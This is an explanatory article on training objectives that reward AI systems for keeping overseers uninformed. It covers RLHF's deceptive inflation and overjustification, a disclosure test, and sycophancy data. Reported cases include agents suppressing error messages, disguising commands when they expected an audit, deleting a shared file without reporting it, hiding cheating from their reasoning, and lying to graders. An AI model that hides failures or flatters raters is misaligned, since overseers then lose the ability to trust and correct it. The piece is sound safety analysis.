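# Training objectives that reward keeping human overseers uninformed

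## How an objective can reward an uninformed overseer

Developers train many AI systems by having a person or a program score their attempts at a task, then adjusting the systems so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Much of the scoring relies on paid raters who compare answers, users who press a thumbs-up button, and customers who complain, so it depends on what those people know. If an assistant cancels the wrong order and the customer never finds out, the customer doesn't complain about it, and the complaint count is the same as if nothing had gone wrong. Some training objectives therefore give a system a better score when its overseers know less.

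Here, an *overseer* is anyone whose judgement, rating, complaint or intervention serves to correct the system. This includes customers as well as annotators and auditors.

A *policy* is the trained system viewed as a rule that maps situations to actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a weather reporter, whose policy determines its answer to each question about each weather report. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. In this example, it is 1 for a correct answer about a measurement in the report and 0 for any other answer. A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want, as a complaint count stands in for service quality.

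For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version. The system starts by acting at random. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm uses these choices to build a *reward model*, which predicts what the person would prefer, and the system then trains to score well on those predictions. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. The system went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, so the reward model supplied the reward nearly all the time and would have repeated any mistake the person made consistently. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024)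 lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems that developers have tuned with RLHF or a variant of it.

### Where the overseer's knowledge comes in

Later papers often cite a small failure from the same 2017 work, in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The policy instead learned to hold the hand in front of the camera, blocking the view of the object. The evaluators approved because this looked like a grasp on a flat image. OpenAI fixed this without changing the task or the training method, by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth more easily.

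An overseer sees part of what a system does, forms a belief about the rest, and rates, complains or stays quiet based on that belief. The reward can depend on what happened only through what the overseer sees and believes. As Friedl and colleagues put it, developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on things they do not observe. If weather reports record temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, nobody can check an answer about sunshine against the truth. A policy that gives its honest best guess can then earn the same rewards throughout training as one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. The two policies give different answers only where the evaluators are wrong.

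Lang and colleagues give a case in which the gap actively pays. An assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only the log. The installation fails. The assistant can leave the error message in the log, or it can add a short instruction that discards error messages. A rater who compares two failed installations, one with a visible error and one with a quiet log, and who reads quiet logs hopefully, prefers the quiet one. The work is equally bad in both, and the reward goes to the hiding. (Their formal model of this, in which ratings follow the rater's beliefs about what happened, also shows that enough suspicion on the rater's part removes the incentive.)

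### The complaint example

Complaint counts make the arithmetic easy to follow, because the count is a product:

complaints = failures × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures reported

A hypothetical customer-service system handles 1,000 conversations and fails in 200 of them. Customers notice 60% of the failures and report half of those they notice.

| What changes | Failures | Noticed | Reported, of those noticed | Complaints |
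|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 60% | 50% | 60 |
| The system fails half as often | 100 | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| Customers notice half as much | 200 | 30% | 50% | 30 |
| The system warns customers honestly | 200 | 90% | 50% | 90 |

An objective that rewards a low count scores the second and third rows the same. At the starting rates, preventing a failure removes 0.3 of a complaint on average (0.6 × 0.5), and so does hiding one completely. The two are unlikely to be equally hard. Hiding a failure may take only a confident closing sentence, while preventing one may take better information or a capability the system lacks.

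Honestly warning customers scores worse than either of the other options. With the warning, 180 customers know about their problem instead of 120, so 60 more can do something about it. But complaints rise from 60 to 90, which makes the score worse by half. To bring complaints back down to 60 while still warning people, the system would have to cut its failures by a third, from 200 to about 133.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the warning leaves the reporting share at 50%. A customer who hears of a mistake together with an apology and a remedy may not bother to complain. If the reporting share fell to a third, the honest system would be back at 60 complaints (200 × 0.9 × ⅓) and would have lost nothing. Whether a complaint count penalizes honesty therefore depends on how customers react to being told, which somebody has to measure.

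### The disclosure test

*Disclosure* means telling the overseer something relevant to their judgement, such as a failure, a gap or a doubt. The *disclosure test* compares the reward for the same work with a problem disclosed and with that problem left out. If leaving it out scores higher, the objective rewards silence. The words "the same work" matter. A comparison between a careful, candid run and a sloppy, secretive one mixes the quality of the work with the candour of the report, and the careful run may win for reasons that have nothing to do with honesty. In the complaint example the work is 200 failures either way, silence yields 60 complaints and disclosure yields 90, so the objective rewards silence. (Running the test on a real objective takes more care than this.)

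An objective penalises disclosure when it scores silence higher. This happens when a rater sees an error in a log and marks the assistant down for the line that reported it.

An objective can also leave disclosure unrewarded without penalising it, so that rewarded behaviour displaces it. Hochberg (2026) illustrates this with a payoff table in *Fixed or just hidden?*. An agent faces a series of tasks, some of which have no legitimate solution. On those it can give up quietly, report that the task has no solution, or cheat. Before anyone intervenes, giving up and reporting both earn 0, while cheating earns 1 minus a deduction for carrying it out. The disclosure test shows no difference, since the same non-result earns 0 with or without the report. But if the deduction is 0.1, cheating earns 0.9. In Hochberg's model a behaviour becomes more frequent only while it earns more than the average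 of all the available behaviours. Reports start below that average, so they die out even though they are never punished.

An objective that ties on the disclosure test therefore still needs to be checked for anything else it rewards in the same situation, even slightly. For example, if it favours short answers by a small margin, a warning that makes an answer longer will lower the score.

Researchers have long worried about this kind of displacement. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that AI might cause harm gradually, as people pursued goals that are easy to measure at the expense of more important ones that are hard to measure. Candour is hard to measure, so a reviewer who removes a penalty on disclosure should expect disclosure to remain unrewarded.

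### No one has to intend it

Training can produce this behaviour even if the system has no desire to fool people. It makes whatever scored well more frequent, regardless of why it scored well. Hochberg compares this to natural selection and retells an experiment with digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs. The researcher, Charles Ofria, eliminated any organism that copied itself faster than its parent did. The population evolved, without any plan, to detect the test and pause copying while it ran.

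Hochberg acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A model has no genes and does not reproduce, and its behaviours share the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), so selection on one can change others. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they help, whereas the usual training methods move a model's behaviour in the direction that raises expected reward. This last difference makes the problem worse, because training can produce behaviour that escapes notice without that behaviour first having to arise by chance.

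Experiments on language models support this account. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a team that trained a range of models in environments with exploitable scoring. Exploits emerged spontaneously in almost every case. Where models graded their own work, they found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more. Where the reward was a proxy metric, cheating was rewarded from the start, so the models didn't need to discover it by chance.

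Whether the result counts as deception depends partly on the definition. Lang and colleagues call it deception, borrowing a definition of the term as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on what the deceiver wants or plans. They acknowledge that other researchers include intention in the definition. The difference matters little to someone reviewing an objective, because the customer with the wrong order is equally uninformed under both definitions.

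Plain error is easy to confuse with this problem. A system that quotes the wrong refund period because its source is out of date has made a mistake, but the objective doesn't reward the mistake. Errors can still turn into this problem, because training on complaints or ratings corrects only the errors that someone noticed. Those that remain will tend to be hard to notice, even if each began as an honest mistake.

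The other case is a system that pursues hidden goals. Lang and colleagues cite a hypothetical example from earlier work, in which a system persuades people that it shares their aims while it plans a later takeover. The problem there would lie inside the system, and the objective could be sound, so examining the objective might not expose it. When an objective rewards silence, a reviewer can find the flaw before training by asking who judges the system and what they can see.

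It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone why an agent hides its actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks wrongly believed that the scorer would audit their transcripts. They disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, and discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning. Hochberg, who recounts the incident, says that it does not establish that training against a monitor had selected for concealment. Agents that expect a check may work out during the task that hiding would help.

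### Six common objectives

The table applies the same questions to objectives that developers and companies use. The last column gives the typical case, but a particular deployment can differ.

| Objective | Who judges | What they can see | How silence is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few complaints | The customer | Their own conversation, and any harm that reaches them | As good service: an unnoticed failure adds nothing to the count |
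| Annotator approval | A paid rater, then a reward model that predicts the rater | The output, and seldom all the work behind it | As sound work, if the rater misses the problem |
| User satisfaction | The user, often straight after the answer | How the answer reads, before they have acted on it | As a good answer: a doubt left out cannot disappoint anyone yet |
| Low escalation rate | A counter that records each handover to a human | The handover, and nothing about the cases that stayed with the system | As a case handled: asking for help costs points, guessing does not |
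| Task completion | An automatic check, or a user who reads the final report | The end state that the check covers, or the system's own account | As a finished task, whatever the side effects |
| Penalties for admitted faults | A grader or monitor that reads what the system wrote | The admission, if there is one | As innocence |

An example from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, illustrates the gap in the task-completion row. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check on free disk space would have passed that run. Across 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating varied by model, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to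 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts how often agents cheat, not how often they keep quiet about it.

Of the six objectives, penalising admitted faults may be the most direct way to teach a model silence, even though it looks the most responsible. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small language-model experiments, found that penalising a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated also removed the mention from its written reasoning, which the penalty did not target. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a run that penalised the reasoning itself. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions that go with cheating became 26% more frequent. The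 share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run and not part of a production model, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the exact percentages.

What overseers can see also changes over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the attention that oversight requires. An alert overseer may examine a plan closely and withhold approval, while a tired one may accept the same plan because it reads fluently. If developers treat approval from either as evidence of success, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next review even shallower. Without any developer intending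 it, the human rater can become what the paper calls "the exploitable part of the reward channel". The paper presents this as a potential loop, based on separate findings about fatigue and about training on approval, and does not measure the whole loop in a deployed system.

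## Working out whether an objective pays for hiding information

Lang and colleagues give a method for checking on paper whether an objective rewards hiding information. The reviewer lists what can happen, what the overseer observes in each case, and what the overseer then believes. The reviewer then scores every available policy twice, once by what happened and once by what the overseer thinks happened. If a different policy scores highest each time, training will favour the one that looks better to the overseer.

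### The three lists for a software installation

The previous section's example of an installation with a hidden error message also has a full version with numbers. An agent working in a user's terminal installs graphics drivers, then chooses whether to try installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, try to install it with the log recording success or failure, or try with error messages suppressed, so that the log still shows a success but no trace of a failure.

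The user gains 1 point from working drivers and another 10 from working CUDA. The user loses 5 points if an attempt fails, and a further r points (r ≥ 0) if the agent hides the failure, because the user may mind the hiding itself.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return, G | Observed return, G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA skipped | Drivers only | 1 | 1 − s(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | Drivers only | −4 − r | 1 − s(5 + r) |
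| CUDA failed openly | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed, either way | Drivers, then CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The *true return* G is the total reward of what happened. The *observed return* G_obs is the return the overseer expects, given what they saw and what they believe. The two differ only when the log shows only drivers. The overseer then believes with probability s, their suspicion, that the agent hid a failure, and with probability 1 − s that it skipped CUDA. Averaging the true returns of these two cases with those weights gives G_obs = 1 − s(5 + r).

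The difference between G_obs and G is the *overestimation error* when G_obs is higher and the *underestimation error* when it is lower. A hidden failure makes the overseer overestimate G by (1 − s)(5 + r), and an innocent decision to skip CUDA makes them underestimate G by s(5 + r).

Training learns G_obs from the overseer's comparisons. In the model, the overseer compares two logs and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return, with a probability that rises from near one half to near one as the difference grows. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the overseer had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same log, and the comparisons are unlimited, the return it infers is G_obs plus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Training therefore maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, while the user wants a high average of G, written J.

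### How much suspicion makes hiding unprofitable

Open and suppressed attempts succeed equally often and look the same when they succeed, so only the failures matter. An open failure scores −4. A hidden one scores 1 − s(5 + r). Hiding pays as long as

1 − s(5 + r) > −4, which means s < 5 / (5 + r).

The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success. If the user doesn't mind hidden failures for their own sake (r = 0), the threshold is 1, and the objective rewards hiding unless the overseer is certain that a quiet log conceals a failure. The overseer has to be 83% sure at r = 1, 50% sure at r = 5, and 20% sure at r = 20.

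Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and the overseer's suspicion is 50%.

| Policy | True average, J | Observed average, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt it openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt it with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the suppressed attempt even though the open one serves the user best. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one, if both its average overestimation error and its J_obs are higher.

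They also trained policies on the choices of a simulated overseer, varying the suspicion and the size of r. The learned behaviour switched from suppressing errors to open installation exactly at the threshold given by the formula. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated overseer was built to follow the model's assumptions, so the test provides no evidence about people.

Anyone analysing a real objective has to measure s, and its value may change. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. The study did not examine suspicion of hiding, but it shows that feedback depends on what raters assume about the agent.

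The problem would disappear if the overseer knew exactly how the agent behaves. An overseer who knew that this agent suppresses errors would read every drivers-only log as a hidden failure. Suspicion would be 100%, and the suppressed policy's observed average would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for any overseer who knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly about both, but they call this assumption unrealistic. In their main model, the overseer's beliefs stay fixed while training changes the policy, so a rater who learned to read logs from a candid agent would have too little suspicion when reading its successor's logs.

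### When the agent pays to look honest

More suspicion is not always better. If CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the user would rather the agent skipped it. An example is a 10% chance of success with r = 1 and an overseer whose suspicion is 90%.

| Policy | True average, J | Observed average, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | −4.4 |
| Attempt it openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
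| Attempt it with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The objective no longer rewards hiding, but it doesn't reward the sensible choice of skipping CUDA either, because that leaves a log that looks like a cover-up. Training instead selects an open attempt to install it, which fails nine times in ten, and the user loses 3.5 points so that the agent can show it hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that, compared with the reference policy, the overseer underestimates the agent less and the true return is lower. The name comes from psychology, where it describes people who come to depend on outside rewards to keep working at a task. They give the example of a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to cover last week's work. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the advisor is better informed, but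 there is no time left to plan the next steps.

When the chance of success is low, no level of rater suspicion makes skipping the task score higher than a suppressed attempt. In J_obs, the suppressed attempt always beats skipping by p(10 + s(5 + r)), where p is the chance of success, because it occasionally produces a visible success and otherwise leaves the same log as skipping. A reviewer who plans to prevent hiding by making raters more distrustful should therefore check what happens on tasks that the agent ought to decline.

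A second example shows overjustification through excessive reporting. The agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Default logging records only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A verbose setting confirms success, but in a long log that the user doesn't want to read. Counting from the point where Python is in place, the published formulas correspond to 5 points for a quiet success, 5 − r for a verbose one and −1 for a failure. The overseer's trust is the probability they give, on seeing a silent log, to NumPy having been installed. With an even chance of success and r = 1:

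| Policy | True average | Observed, trust 10% | Observed, trust 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distrustful overseer gets the long log. The trusting one gets no NumPy at all, and rates the agent higher than anyone who did the work. The switch comes at 30% trust. Installing with default logging is what the user wants, and it can't win at any level of trust, because its successes look like skipping and its failures are visible. (In the simulations the behaviour again followed the formula, except in four cases where verbose logging persisted although the theory predicted skipping.)

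This example also shows a limit of the disclosure test. With the distrustful overseer, the same successful installation scores 4 with the long log and 0.5 without it, so the objective rewards disclosure and passes the test, even though the user gets the worse result. A reviewer has to compare J as well as J_obs, and check how much the extra reporting worsens the result.

### Why one of the two failures must appear

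Suppose that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always looks the same to the overseer. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

The proof is short. For any course of events, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaged over everything a policy does, this becomes

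average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J.

The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for the selected policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one. If it has more overestimation, then together with its higher J_obs this makes it a case of deceptive inflation. If it has less underestimation, then together with its lower J this makes it a case of overjustification.

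Determinism matters before this algebra, because it guarantees that standard RLHF infers G_obs. The derivation of that result fails when observations are noisy.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. It defines a policy's evaluation error, the overseers' average misjudgement, as J_obs − J. The selected policy's evaluation error must exceed the best policy's by at least as much as the user loses in true return. In the first CUDA table, the user loses 0.5 and the extra evaluation error is 1.5. If a reviewer can show that evaluation error never differs by more than half a point between any two policies, the user can lose at most half a point of true return from training on that feedback.

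Overestimation alone doesn't prove that the objective selected the wrong policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the selected policy looks better than it is but is still the best one available, and others where it looks worse than it is and a better one exists. The theorem also covers events the agent did not cause. In one example, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state. The agent can pass through a second, rewarding state, but the extra delay would reveal where it started. Training can favour giving up that reward to hide the bad start. A service agent might likewise leave out an outage that somebody else caused.

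Overseers also cannot always fix this by judging differently. In another example, two of three options look identical, but the better of the two occasionally slips into the third, which looks different. Outcomes that look the same earn the same reward, so if the overseer prefers the shared look, the policy takes the worse of the two options because it produces that look reliably. If the overseer prefers the look of the third option, the policy takes that one. It never takes the best option, whatever rule the overseer uses to choose between observations.

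### Teaching the system what the overseer believes

Standard RLHF wrongly treats the overseer's verdict as a judgment of what happened, instead of what the overseer believed had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains the correction using the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its target. If the learning system has the information that the overseer believed the hand had closed on the ball, it can count the approval in favour of grasping rather than hovering in front of the camera.

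Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the overseer's beliefs as a table of probabilities, with one row for each possible log. The algorithm then looked for rewards that would reproduce the overseer's choices, given those beliefs. They tried this in four settings where standard RLHF had failed to find the best policy, with r = 1 in all four.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled |
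|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Attempts openly | Skips CUDA (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Default logging (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Verbose logging | Default logging (best) |

The repair found the optimal policy in three of the four. The overseer was again simulated, so the experimenters could supply the beliefs exactly.

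The failure in the first row occurs because the overseer's choices don't fully reveal what they value. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the overseer considers the two cases equally likely, their choices show that a success log is worth 11 on average, but not how much each kind of success is worth. A learner could conclude that both are worth 11, or that success with errors suppressed is worth 12 and open success is worth 10, since both conclusions fit the same choices. The second conclusion raises the suppressed policy's average from 3 to 3.5 and lowers the open policy's from 3.5 to 3, so the agent hides failures even though the system models the overseer perfectly.

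Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 shows that the overseer's choices determine the return function only up to an added constant and an added function that arises from assigning rewards to states and averages to zero under the overseer's belief for every possible log. They call the set of such functions the *ambiguity* and write it as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **Γ** turns rewards for states into returns and **B** turns returns into what the overseer expects on seeing each log. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines what the overseer values, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

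The ambiguity is zero in the NumPy example, so both successes there were expected. It is nonzero in the CUDA example, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. The score of three out of four therefore makes the repair look more dependable than it is. They also give a case in which modelling the beliefs correctly can do worse than ignoring them. Two options look alike and are equally good, and a third is better. Standard RLHF picks the third, while a learner that accounts for the ambiguity may learn rewards that rank one of the first two highest.

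A reviewer can usefully ask whether a good way and a bad way of reaching the same successful result leave the same evidence. If they do, a better model of the overseer may not help, and the overseer needs to see more.

Writing down the beliefs is hard as well. Lang and Forré concede that people don't form probabilities over whole sequences of events, and that nobody could list them if they did. They propose describing beliefs through features, higher-level properties that are each present to some degree, such as whether a proof is correct. The value of an episode is then the sum of its features, weighted by how much the person cares about each. They also don't require an exact model. The assumed model only has to be able to represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows, and leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal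 representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

Li and colleagues object that such approaches need hand-specified belief states, which don't transfer to open-ended agent tasks. They propose a second model that reads everything the agent did and reports deception, and a verifier that checks the report before any penalty applies. If the verifier is perfect and the best policy is honest, deception no longer benefits the agent once the expected penalty exceeds the extra evaluation error. In the first CUDA table, the penalty would have to average more than 1.5 points.

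### When withholding information helps the human

Standard RLHF rewards an agent according to the overseer's opinion. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that instead receives the same reward as the human. In this setting, called an *assistance game*, only the human knows what the reward depends on, and each of them may see only part of the situation.

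The CUDA example has the opposite result here. The assistant works on a machine with logging turned off, and an installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the human does nothing and earns 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and earns half a point on average. The best assistant turns logging on and reveals its own failures, because its reward depends on the human's decision rather than the human's opinion.

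Even so, Emmons and colleagues show that such an assistant sometimes does best by *interfering with observations*, which means choosing an action that tells the human less about the situation when another action would have the same effects and tell them more. One signal tells the human less than another if it could be produced from the other by deleting parts or adding noise, without knowing the true situation. They find three incentives for this interference.

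An assistant may have an incentive to hide information because doing so lets it communicate something it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, only some of which work with the other software on the machine. The assistant can remove entries from the list but cannot tell the human which versions work. It removes the incompatible ones, so whichever version the human picks will work. This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send the human messages freely. A human who knows the assistant's policy also learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, when human and assistant both play optimally, there is always a best solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere with what the human observes.

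Another incentive to hide information is to learn what the human wants. In one example, a human chooses between two computers that differ only in the make of their processors, which matters little to them. Later, the assistant must choose between a machine built for graphics processors and one built for ordinary processors, which matters ten times as much. If the assistant makes the first choice look like the second, the human's pick reveals the preference the assistant needs. If every preference is equally likely, the human loses half a point on average from this trick and gains five. Two-way communication removes this incentive too, as does a human willing to use the first choice as a signal. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but a human who takes the display at face value believes something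 false.

The last incentive to hide information comes from human error. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values. A short summary identifies only the better setting, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4. In the model, people make more mistakes when the options seem close. A user who learns from the manual that the difference is only 1 picks the wrong setting about 27% of the time, compared with about 2% for a user who reads the summary. The average result is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary's advantage is small and depends on how error-prone the user is. The manual is better for someone who chooses almost at random.

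In a simulated shopping task, a human chooses among five products, and an assistant can hide some of them. Each product has one quality that the human sees and another that the assistant may see. Over 30,000 simulated rounds per setting, an assistant with no private information did worse with each additional product it hid. The more the assistant knew that the human didn't, the more it gained by hiding products, until hiding them left too much of the human's own knowledge unused. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself.

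These results mean that a reviewer can't treat every omission as a sign of a bad objective, since a good summary may also leave out detail. The reviewer needs to know whether the omission improves the human's decision or only their rating, which is where the two CUDA examples differ. It also helps to ask whether the assistant could have disclosed the information instead. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so some useful filtering would remain. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they filter and let users override it.

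### What both models leave out

Lang and colleagues leave out speech, which is the most important omission for a conversational system. They assume that what the overseer sees depends only on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions. They mention but set aside the case of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. A reviewer can add the agent's report to the list of observations, but must then estimate how much overseers believe it.

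The humans in both models are also simpler than real people. Lang and colleagues model the overseer as a single person with fixed values who computes expected returns. Emmons and colleagues model one human and one assistant, and they did not test their model of human error on people. The assistant in their model shares the human's goals perfectly, which no developer can assume of a trained system.

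The first model leaves out harm that comes after the rating. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on feedback given with hindsight, points out that Lang and colleagues count only the value of the interaction itself, not what happens to a user who later acts on a false belief.

Finally, both models describe optimal policies, and training may stop well short of one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The researchers led some versions of each checkpoint to believe that the grader rewards finished tasks while the leadership demands honesty, and led others to believe the reverse. They then measured how often each version broke an explicit promise or fabricated a report. The early checkpoint behaved much the same under both beliefs, but the late one lied far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded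 finished tasks. Analyzing the reward on paper may therefore predict the behavior of a heavily trained system better than that of a lightly trained one.

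## Approval ratings from paid annotators

Lang and colleagues' theory does not settle how real raters behave. In ordinary RLHF, a paid annotator reads one or two answers, often on a subject outside their field, and judges them within minutes. The annotator may prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user, which rewards *sycophancy*, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. They may also accept a wrong answer because its argument sounds good. Researchers have measured both errors but disagree about how much ordinary RLHF contributes to each.

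### Agreement against correction

Most later work responds to the argument in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper began by testing five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and analysed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user named Plath as the author. The paper reports that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

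To find out whether human ratings encourage this, they turned to HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature mattered:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on how the two answers compare on feature i, αᵢ is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

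Sharma and colleagues then ran something close to a disclosure test, using 266 misconceptions to compare answers that convincingly agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. When the correction gave no explanation, Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. That figure reflects polish as well as candour, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing answer still did so 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers, who had no internet access during the task, also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

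Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. *Best-of-N sampling*, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the answers picked by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, whereas a perfect judge would have picked sycophantic answers about 25% of the time. For roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

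### Newer measurements of what raters prefer

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examines HH-RLHF and adds two more datasets. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, scored how far each answer agreed with the user and labelled whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on false moral or interpersonal claims |
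|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small and partly justified. On correct factual claims, the gap in HH-RLHF is +14.5 points, so crowd-workers often rewarded agreement with users who were right. The study warns that such data may still teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded. Differences between datasets suggest that the preference depends on the raters and their instructions. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against agreeing with false moral claims, while Chatbot Arena's voters leaned heavily towards it. The study audits ratings but does not train a model on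 them, so it cannot show how much sycophancy would result.

Raters may also reward milder omissions. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

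A modest preference in the ratings can have a large effect on the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Agreement with false claims becomes more common exactly when answers that agree have a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers that don't.

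Suppose every agreeing answer earns one fixed reward and every correction earns another. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time, the gap between the two rewards under the standard reward-model formula is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A model that initially agrees with a false claim 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10. If raters instead chose the correction 55% of the time, β = 10 would cut the rate from 20% to about 3%.

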